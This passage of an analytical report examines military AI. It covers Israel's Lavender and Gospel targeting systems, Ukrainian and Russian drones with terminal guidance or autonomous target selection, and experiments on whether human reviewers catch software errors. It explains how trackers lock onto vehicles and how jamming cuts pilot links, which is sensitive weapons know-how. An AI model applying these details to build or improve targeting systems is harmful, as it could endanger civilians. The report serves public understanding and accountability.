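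The IDF's account and the officers' account contradict each other on two points. The IDF denies that any AI predicts who is a terrorist, but in the 2023 lecture one of its own officers described a system for finding "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people of flesh and blood made the decisions. The public evidence supports the officers on this point, unless the army had abandoned the system by the time of the war. The officers also say that a fixed number of permitted deaths applied to junior militants as a class, which the IDF flatly denies. Outsiders cannot settle this second dispute without seeing the orders.

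No outsider can check the list of names, the cut-off score on any given day, the sample behind the 90% figure, or which strikes began with a score. The British defence think tank RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems. Sir David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, urged similar caution in The National (2024) and argued that any failures were due to bad human rules rather than faulty machines.

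The officers' account largely supports him. People chose the cut-off, the number of deaths permitted, the bombs and the policy of striking homes. But a permissive rule does limited harm when each attack requires a lengthy investigation first, and the software removed that limit. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Nobody has published an error rate for the older, slower process, so there is no way to know whether he was right.

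### Where drones came into it

Drones played a smaller part in the reported process than phones did. The IDF lists aerial imagery and airborne sensors among the sources that may help identify a target, but does not say how much either contributes to a Lavender entry. The officers described the strikes on junior militants' homes as bombings by the air force.

Drones had a clearer role in protecting civilians. A source who had worked on power targets said that in earlier wars the army telephoned residents, fired warning missiles and used drone video to check that people were leaving the tower. Residents said that in October 2023 the army destroyed at least two occupied towers without warning.

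Abreu, Delpuech and Layan (2024), writing for Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, call Lavender a "blueprint" for signature drone strikes, in which a force attacks someone because their behaviour fits a pattern. They found that alleged drone strikes had killed or injured at least 18 journalists, four of them in clearly marked press vests. The vests should have been visible to a drone's camera, which makes these cases troubling whatever role software had. Showing that Lavender led to any particular strike would require the record of how that journalist became a target.

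### What later reporting and inquiries have added

A Washington Post investigation, using other sources, corroborated some of +972's account. Three people familiar with the systems told the newspaper that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, according to The Jerusalem Post. They named the same kinds of evidence, such as WhatsApp groups and changes of phone. They also said the scores fed into the Gospel, which analysts could query, so the two systems were less separate than +972 had suggested.

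The Post also found a weakness in the safeguard the IDF puts most weight on, the commander's decision. According to the reprint in NZ Herald, a former senior officer said that reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or from AI. Commanders cannot be more sceptical of AI findings if they do not know which ones they are. An internal audit found that some of the software for processing Arabic misunderstood important slang, so an analyst who checked a score against the translated intercept might have met the same error.

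Software also helped to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. Suppose half of a district's phones have moved south, and a program halves its estimate of the number of people in every house. A home with ten residents now counts as five. Families tend to leave or stay together, so there are probably either ten people inside or none. One source described a general order to strike anything with five expected deaths or fewer, and this house would qualify. Human Rights Watch found planning data that the military had apparently published by mistake, and the population figures in it were consistent with a ten-year-old census.

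In January 2026 Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a death toll of around 70,000 in Gaza, after long disputing the Health Ministry's figures. A United Nations commission concluded in 2025 that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. Legal scholarship published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, cites the commission's finding when discussing Israel's decision-support systems. The finding concerns the campaign as a whole and does not establish what Lavender did in any one strike.

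Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak go further and find that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. They discuss their analysis in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org. *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (2026), an op-ed published by Israel National News the same month, takes the opposite view and presents the system as inevitable in such a war. The law tolerates reasonable mistakes, and human analysts make them too. An army is harder to defend when it knows roughly how many of its targets are wrong and has the means to look for them, but checks only whether each target is a man.

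Ben Daniel, writing in +972, argues that the law applies to attacks one at a time and so barely covers thousands of them taken together. He recounts that two days into the war the chief of staff told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu reportedly replied that he didn't care about targets. If the account is accurate, the government wanted more bombing than the existing procedures could justify, and software that produced targets faster removed that obstacle.

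Turkey's state broadcaster, TRT Haber, summarised the same article in *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, which reports that by August 2026 the army had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of attacks. It adds that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after the software had marked them. If so, the army's records would count the killing of a man whom Lavender marked by mistake as a success.

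## Ukrainian drones that complete an attack without a pilot

On many Ukrainian attack drones, the software takes over after a person has chosen the target, whereas the Gospel and Lavender are used before anyone approves an attack. The drone's pilot marks a vehicle on the video, and the drone flies the last few hundred metres by itself, even if it loses contact with the pilot. Engineers call this terminal guidance, and soldiers call it last-mile autonomy. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that Ukraine and Russia both use it routinely. The article also describes a Russian drone that apparently chose its own target, without a pilot, in the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

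### Why the last few hundred metres are the hardest

Most of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that carry explosives and crash into the target. The pilot steers the drone by radio while watching live video from its camera. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken roughly with the square of the distance, so if the pilot is 5 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 250 metres from it, the noise reaching the drone is 400 times as strong as the pilot's commands.

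Tens of thousands of jammers line the front, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment out to 200 or 300 metres. The pilot's link to the drone therefore tends to fail just when the pilot has to steer most precisely.

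The link between pilot and drone can also fail without any Russian jamming. Ukrainian jammers interfere with Ukrainian drones, and a drone that drops behind a hill or a building loses radio contact. According to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former pilot who is now an analyst in Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives sometimes break the satellite link on the Hornet, a mid-range attack drone. Even a working link may be too slow. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck travelling at 50 km/h moves 28 to 42 metres.

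Some units avoid radio by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. These now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The pilot can see the video feed and steer until impact, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

### From a mark on the screen to the impact

CSIS describes the procedure for VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, then flies the drone to the target area while watching a screen that shows the video, an enlarged view in one corner and the signal-to-noise ratio. If jamming becomes severe on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. When the drone reaches the target area, the pilot looks for the target, confirms it by eye and activates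 the lock.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes a similar module, demonstrated the lock on a moving truck for CSIS. The pilot flipped one switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. From then on, one algorithm followed the truck and another flew the drone, while a neural network kept correcting the truck's outline.

A simple tracker of this kind stores the patch of image inside the square. In the next frame, it searches nearby for the best match and moves the square there. It also updates the stored image, because the truck grows and changes shape on the screen as the drone approaches. If the square drifts to the left of the picture, the flight program turns the drone left. All of this runs on a small onboard computer, so it continues when the radio link is lost.

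A tracker only has to find the same patch of the image again. Unlike Maven's detectors, it doesn't need to recognise a truck, so it will follow whatever the pilot marked, including a civilian van that the pilot mistook for a military one.

Updating the stored image can also make the tracker follow the wrong object. If the truck passes behind a tree, the best match may be another vehicle nearby, and once the program stores that vehicle's appearance, it will follow it instead of the truck. Smoke, dust or a change of light can have the same effect. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The footage can't show exactly what went wrong.

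A pilot can correct or call off the attack only while the link to the drone lasts. During that time, the pilot of a VGI-9 drone can make small corrections after the lock, and CSIS says that in Ukrainian practice operators can override autonomous functions. If a drone flies at 25 metres a second, the pilot locks on 500 metres from the target and jamming cuts the link at 300 metres, the pilot has 8 seconds to intervene, and no one can intervene during the remaining 12 seconds before impact.

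Locking on from a kilometre away would give the pilot 28 seconds instead of 8, but the target would look much smaller on the screen and be harder to identify. Suppose the camera has a 90-degree field of view and the picture is 720 pixels wide. At 500 metres the picture spans a kilometre, and a six-metre truck seen from the side is about 4 pixels long. At 100 metres it is about 22 pixels long. A zoom lens or a sharper camera would show the truck in more pixels, but many FPV drones still send low-resolution analogue video because it is cheap and reliable.

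In Channel 24's *Останні 500 метрів війни*, Vladyslav Plaksin, co-owner of the drone maker PG Robotics, acknowledges that the whole concept is in doubt if the operator can't get a good lock or isn't confident in the picture before handing over control. He adds that the better the enemy's jammers protect a target, the better the link the operator needs just to see it.

### Hit rates, prices and numbers

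The most prominent hit rates come from CSIS, which puts success at about 10 to 20% without this kind of guidance and 70 to 80% with it. It says a unit can often use one or two drones on a target instead of eight or nine. The study describes the improvement in hit rate as three- to fourfold, although a rise from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold. Front-line pilots told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15% of the time, and that even the best pilots manage only 30 to 50%. For an expert who already hits 40% of the time, a rate of 75% would be slightly less than double.

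These figures come from interviews, many of them with people who make or use the systems, and CSIS does not say how many flights they are based on. Units may also save guided drones for clear days and large vehicles, which would raise the hit rate regardless of the software. "Hit" is also a fairly loose term. CSIS says the drone will probably strike the tank or trench somewhere within a "reasonable radius", but not necessarily where it would do serious damage.

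The Fourth Law claims a smaller gain for its current module, the TFL-1. According to Hindustan Times, the company says the module makes the hit rate two to five times higher and costs from $150, or 10 to 20% of the price of a drone. In 2025 CSIS had put the price of the company's module at $50 to $100. If the module only doubles the hit rate and adds 20% to the price of a drone, the cost of each hit still falls by 40%. An army short of drones and pilots would want it even if the larger claims were exaggerated.

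Other makers were much less enthusiastic. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War. He said quadcopters struggled to get within range, lost moving targets, and carried cameras that could not recognise a target at 500 metres. Two months earlier, CSIS had reported that onboard recognition worked at an average of 1 kilometre in combat. The companies may have been using different cameras, or CSIS may have heard mainly about the best results.

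In September 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, ran what they called the first large test of the technology under a single scenario. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Seven companies took part, with up to three attempts each, and the six that hit at least twice were recommended for procurement.

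The test is better evidence than a sales figure, and it suggests real progress since the "raw" technology of 2025. But it was not very demanding. A module that hits 60% of the time would get at least two hits out of three in about 65% of such tests. The published accounts mention no jamming, decoys or other vehicles that the tracker might have followed by mistake.

The number of these drones is harder to establish. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it would buy in 2025, or about a million, according to Breaking Defense (2025). No published count shows that it received that many. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither army was using AI drones at scale, and that both had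 turned to fibre-optic cable while the software matured.

By September 2026 the ministry said that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but it gave no starting number. The armed forces were using more than 70 different models of AI and machine-vision systems to strike targets, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many drones carried them. McAuliffe writes in *Lethal algorithms* that there are no reliable totals for drones with AI guidance, and that reports suggest they are a small percentage of the millions of drones both sides have deployed.

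### Drones that search for a target

With terminal guidance, a person picks the object to be attacked. Other software is given an area and a category of target, such as fuel tanks in a certain district. A detector marks candidates and the drone attacks one of them without further human input, which makes it an autonomous weapon system. A false alarm may lead such a drone to attack where there is no lawful target at all, whereas a drone using terminal guidance may slip from the marked truck to something nearby.

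Wreckage alone rarely shows whether a drone chose its own target. A drone with no antenna for receiving commands had no pilot in flight, but it may have been flying to coordinates entered beforehand. Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov warned that Russia's long-range Geran drones can find their way by comparing the ground below with stored images (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). This helps a drone navigate without satellites but doesn't require it to choose a target. Investigators need to read a drone's software to establish that it chose its target.

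On 6 July 2026 a small fixed-wing drone flew into Zaporizhzhia with about five others, none of which transmitted radio signals. Operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. The drone missed the station and struck a wall of a block of flats where people had taken shelter. The explosion fatally injured Oleksiy Svirin, Roman Karpiy and Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting.

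The New York Times published an investigation in August, which Hindustan Times summarises. Inside two of the drones, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs from $249 and is popular with students and startups. The module was not encrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that specified what to attack. They concluded that the software had most likely picked out the station's propane tanks. Bondar called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

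The investigators were Ukrainian and had an interest in the findings, but readable code is much stronger evidence than a missing antenna. "Most likely" leaves some doubt about which object the drone was aiming at. The error that killed three people may also have been in the steering, since a drone can recognise a tank correctly and fly into the building next to it. A drone flying to a target marked by a pilot could miss in the same way. But because this drone had no link to a pilot, nobody could have seen the people by the wall and turned it away. The decision to send explosives towards a petrol station in a city was made by people.

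McAuliffe calls the same strike "partial autonomy" because operators picked the general area. Under the ICRC's definition, the weapon would still count as autonomous. *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, an NPR report carried by the Florida station WGCU, said in November that some experts thought such weapons were still months away, but if the investigators read the code correctly, Russia had already used one.

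Evidence for other Russian cases is weaker. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist reported swarms of drones that selected targets and needed no operator to authorise the strike. The Institute for the Study of War, which relayed his account, said Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six. McAuliffe writes that Ukrainian analysts found a similar computer in Russia's V2U drone, and that versions from late 2025 had no external communications hardware. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, said Russia was using AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and Gerans against Kyiv. He added that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors.

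Most public information about these drones comes from Ukrainian officials and companies. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukraine had used a drone in Crimea that selected targets without contact with a pilot, but that the country wasn't mass-producing it. In May 2025 he had announced a "mothership" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and can find and strike targets by itself. The Institute for the Study of War said it was unclear how autonomous the mothership was, because it was still being tested on the battlefield. Reports of autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut are also doubtful, since the drones may have been following a pre-programmed plan.

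Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases in June 2025, falls somewhere between the two uses. According to Ukraine, some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when the drones detected their targets. People had chosen the bases and the routes, but it is unclear from this account whether they had also chosen each aircraft.

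### How much of the decision stays with the pilot

The main argument for terminal guidance is that it improves the part of the attack that pilots do badly and leaves them the part that requires judgement. It may also be safer for people nearby, because a jammed drone without guidance may crash in a yard or on a road instead of reaching its intended target. This is plausible, but none of the published hit rates measure civilian harm. The guidance also shortens training to between 30 minutes and a day, according to CSIS. Pilots can learn to lock onto a truck in that time, but probably not to tell whether it is military or civilian.

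Critics worry that after a drone locks onto a truck, a man beside it may raise his hands or an ambulance may pull up. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, doubts that autonomous weapons can distinguish a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender. Her warning applies most directly to drones that search for targets, but a tracker that only matches patches of an image can't make that distinction either.

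Defenders of self-guided drones can reply that nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and that under heavy jamming the pilot of an ordinary drone loses control at the same point. Compared with those weapons, self-guidance takes away very little human control. It takes away more compared with a fibre-optic drone, whose pilot can turn it away until the last second. A commander who has both kinds of drone, and a target within reach of the cable, would need a good reason to use the self-guided one, since nobody can call it off.

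Interceptor drones are an easier case because the drones they target carry no one who could surrender, although falling wreckage could still hurt people on the ground. RBC-Ukraine reported that some Ukrainian interceptors fly to an incoming Russian attack drone by themselves after an operator locks onto it.

A longer-term worry is that there is little difference between a drone that waits for a pilot to mark a target and one that doesn't. Hindustan Times points out that both may have the same airframe, camera and computer and differ only in their software. Terminal guidance is the first of five steps in The Fourth Law's plan. The others are automatic bombing, target recognition, navigation without satellites, and automatic take-off and landing, so that a pilot would eventually just launch the drone and mark a point on a map. ZIR, another Ukrainian maker, told CSIS that it was working towards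 a drone that can find and attack targets in a set zone without communications. CSIS reports that ZIR's software can identify not only tanks but also civilian cars and minivans, which both soldiers and civilians drive, as types of target.

A ban on drones that search for targets would therefore be hard to verify, whatever the governments now negotiating in Geneva decide. Ukrainian makers encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, which makes sense in a war, but the encryption would also prevent an investigator from reading the code as the specialists in Zaporizhzhia did.

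Ukraine's stated policy doesn't make clear whether a person must choose every target. In the English version of its September statement, the defence ministry says that AI makes strikes more effective but "the decision to use it is made by a human". This could mean that a person chooses each target, or only that a person decides when to switch the AI on. In the Ukrainian text quoted by LB.ua, a person decides on "use", but the ministry doesn't specify the use of what. RBC-Ukraine reports that soldiers will decide whether to use the guidance on particular missions. Even a drone that searches for its own targets would satisfy the looser reading, because someone decides to launch it.

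CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon in law or policy. The people CSIS interviewed wanted as much autonomy as possible, with human input limited to decisions on engagement. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an AI drone programmer in the National Guard who goes by "Jack" described the current state as "task-level autonomy", meaning tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance.

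Ukrainian specialists have also warned against giving drones much more autonomy. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman said in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares camera images with stored examples but does not "understand" a situation as an operator does. Another expert in the article warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. He expects operators to remain necessary for years, but in his example the operator only guides the drone to the right area, where it searches for and identifies the target on its own.

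## Experiments on whether people catch the software's mistakes

Nobody can correct a drone that has lost its link to the pilot, but a person can review the output of Maven Smart System, the Gospel and Lavender before an attack. The case for these systems depends heavily on that person noticing the software's mistakes. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with students, survey panels and officer cadets. The results differ considerably, partly because researchers gave participants very different things to check.

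The experiments deal almost entirely with errors of commission, a form of automation bias in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. They provide little evidence about errors of omission, in which a person misses something the software did not flag, such as the file on the school in Minab. Psychologists also study the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgement.

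### A robot that answered at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale pictures of places, each shown for 650 milliseconds with a symbol indicating whether enemies or civilians were there. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how sure they were.

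A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participants. It had introduced itself as fallible, but they did not know its answers were random. They chose again, then decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First identifications that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
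| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Identifications that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

After the robot disagreed, the online participants did worse than chance. The robot's agreement was just as uninformative, but it raised people's confidence by about 16 percentage points. The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, and online participants reversed 65.1% of their identifications when a plain machine disagreed with them in a text box.

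Participants used some judgement in deciding whether to follow the robot. They were less likely to change a right answer than a wrong one, and less likely to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Those who kept their first answer had been about 66% confident in it on average, compared with 49% for those who switched.

Switching may even have been sensible, given what they believed about the robot. Suppose a person is right 72% of the time, an adviser is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the adviser will be right about 61% of the time, so the person should usually switch. If the adviser is only guessing, the person's first answer will still be right 72% of the time, so switching is a mistake. The online participants rated the robot's skill at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and nobody told them during the task how often either had been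 right. An analyst who never learns whether an approved target was the correct one is in much the same position.

The task was a memory test with a military framing, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that it does not resemble real target identification. Participants had unlimited time to think, but they could not look at the symbol again to check their answer. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison. People might have deferred just as often to a confident stranger, so the experiment shows how readily unsure people defer to a machine, but not whether its being a machine made a difference.

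### What people know about AI

A much larger experiment did compare human and machine advisers. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, later published in *International Studies Quarterly*), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to judge whether an aircraft was their own country's or an enemy's from features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

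In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its opinion was right.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. They think complete novices distrust the algorithm, people with slight knowledge trust it too much, and the best informed judge it more realistically.

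The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. A well-informed person who switches 16% of the time could be rejecting bad advice or ignoring good advice the rest of the time. Few participants were experts, also, and only 25 correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI. Each practice round had two possible answers, and the average participant got barely more than half of the rounds right, so many had little skill of their own to rely on.

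### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. This time they counted mistakes, but only in the easier rounds, where people could check the adviser's answer against a guide.

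The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the rounds with an AI adviser, and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because the adviser was often right. In rounds where it was wrong, the researchers' model puts the chance of following it at about 8% for a cadet and 18% for a civilian. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's credentials, switching their answers nearly twice as often for one described as extensively tested.

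Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, according to the paper. That would make distrust far more common than overtrust, but the figure is probably misleading because the total seems to include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the cadet. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 such rounds in all, and the paper reports 516. A cadet who was right from the start, and whose adviser agreed, had no reason to switch but would apparently count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

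The researchers suggest that military education made the cadets harder to mislead, but concede that they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. They also took the survey three years after the civilians, by which time many more people had used AI tools. The difference between the groups remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but the groups may differ in other ways. Cadets may just be more reluctant to change their minds, since they switched less often regardless of who advised them.

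### Military personnel who discounted the software

Two other experiments with military participants found no sign that people deferred to AI, and one found the reverse. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested 81 trainee officers in Australia on film clips of about 20 seconds each. In each clip, a person of unknown allegiance, who might be carrying a rifle, a camera or a phone, approached a friendly soldier or walked past one. The participant controlled a remote gun with a mouse and had orders to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

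Some clips had boxes and labels like those of a commercial detector, and the researchers deliberately made some of the labels wrong. Neither the correct labels nor the wrong ones made a detectable difference to the decisions. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the longer report on the project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits this finding to fairly simple scenes in which people trust their own eyes.

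The experiment was also small. Each participant watched 12 clips, making 972 decisions in all. If a third of the decisions were made under each type of labelling and about four in five were correct, the researchers would probably have noticed a difference of nine percentage points. They could easily have missed a five-point difference, though a rise of that size in wrongful shootings would matter a great deal in a war.

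The Israeli experiment was much larger and closer to the systems used in Gaza. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would harm many civilians. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says that giving participants more detailed information closed this gap, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

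The researchers measured how often people approved strikes proposed by each source, not how often they caught bad ones. Soldiers who approved 80% of an intelligence officer's mistaken proposals and 70% of a program's would be averse to the algorithm, yet they would still miss most of its mistakes. Holbrook's participants could have shown the same preference for humans if they had been offered a human adviser, so the two results are easier to reconcile than they first appear.

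Survey participants also have no superior demanding more targets. One commenter on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the paper, wondered whether people behaved differently because researchers were watching them. Another, citing the paper's tables, reported that men, conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, soldiers' state of mind in wartime may matter as much as their trust in software.

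*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, gives some of the reasons for this distrust. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant advised by a robot described following it blindly, but these answers are weak evidence of behaviour because few people would admit to blind obedience, and they may not recognise it in themselves.

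Across these experiments, people seem to rely on software most when they are unsure and have nothing else to go by. The Australian trainees, who could see the rifle, ignored the label, while Holbrook's participants, who had only a fading memory, deferred to the robot. An analyst with clear video of a marked truck is more like the trainees. Someone asked to confirm that a man with a high score belongs to Hamas has no such visible evidence, which makes the Israeli team's finding of distrust more interesting and worth repeating in conditions closer to those of a war.

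### Two Patriot shootdowns and an airliner

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Patriot has to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and incoming missiles. An error by the automated system started a cascade of human and technical failures. Horowitz and Kahn, whose sources include a 2004 report by the British Ministry of Defence, attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and its equipment for recognising friendly aircraft, and also to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

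That practice makes the Patriot cases different from any of the experiments. A crew member who accepted the system's classification was doing what the organisation normally did, and may not have been unusually gullible. Kahn and colleagues argue similarly that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an AI program more than its accuracy warrants, senior officers are responsible for the resulting errors, and testing individuals will not reveal the problem. The crews also had a strong reason not to wait, because a real missile could have killed them while they checked.

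People have also caused disasters by overriding a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement. A commander whose only lesson from the Patriot accidents was to distrust software might repeat the Vincennes crew's error. Palantir's newer tools for flagging doubtful targets in Maven depend on staff believing a warning that may contradict what they already think.

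### What a review of 244 vehicles would catch

None of the experiments measured how many mistaken targets would get through a real review, but what that number depends on can be illustrated with invented numbers. Of the 244 boxes labelled "launcher" in the example from Project Maven's drone video, 45 marked real launchers and 199 marked other vehicles. If reviewers kept all 45 launchers, the number of mistaken targets left would depend on what share of the 199 false alarms they rejected.

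| False alarms rejected | False alarms approved | Total approved | Approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 199 | 244 | 82% |
| Half | about 100 | about 145 | 69% |
| 90% | about 20 | about 65 | 31% |
| 97.5% | about 5 | about 50 | 10% |

If reviewers rejected nine out of ten false alarms, almost a third of the targets they approved would still be wrong, because false alarms outnumbered launchers by more than four to one. To reduce the errors to one approval in ten, reviewers would have to reject 194 of the 199 false alarms.

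At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 244 vehicles in about 81 minutes. An Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's junior targets, though Kahn and colleagues think that reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. At three minutes each, the work would take about 12 hours. The extra time helps only if the reviewer can use it, for example to look at earlier video or call up another sensor. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time and still deferred to a robot whose advice was random.

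Suspicious reviewers may also reject real targets. If they reject 90% of the false alarms but also nine of the real launchers the software found, they approve 36 launchers and about 20 other vehicles. About 36% of the approvals are then wrong, slightly more than before, and the nine rejected launchers can still fire.

A more accurate detector would help more than most kinds of review, but it may make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an improved detector marks 50 vehicles, 45 of them launchers. A reviewer who approves all 50 will be wrong only 10% of the time, so the force is better off than with the old detector and a careful reviewer. But if the unit moves somewhere new and the detector's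 accuracy collapses, as Maven's did in snow, there is a danger that reviewers will keep approving everything out of habit.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Training is the most popular remedy. People with military training did better in the West Point experiment, which is encouraging, but they were not assigned to training at random, so the experiment does not show that training caused the difference. A direct test would randomly assign half of a class to a course on the software's typical mistakes, then give everyone the same mixture of good and bad advice. The researchers would also need to count how often the trained group rejected good advice, because a course that only made people more suspicious would lead them to reject more bad advice too.

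Another proposal is to make people reach their own view before they see the recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues recommend this, citing an experiment in which measures that forced people to think reduced their over-reliance on AI when planning healthy meals. Yet Holbrook's own participants had recorded a judgement before the robot spoke, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Committing first may have helped a little, which can't be determined without a comparison group that heard the robot's opinion first, but it wasn't enough when people doubted their own answer. A recorded first judgement would still help an investigator see which decisions the software had changed.

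The most relevant test of a safeguard was the second Israeli experiment, which showed people the evidence behind a recommendation. These explanations reduced distrust of the software and, according to the abstract, made people's evaluations more thoughtful. Reducing distrust is an improvement only if the recommended targets are sound. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Language models are a particular worry because they can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer. None of the experiments with cadets and trainee officers tested advice from language models.

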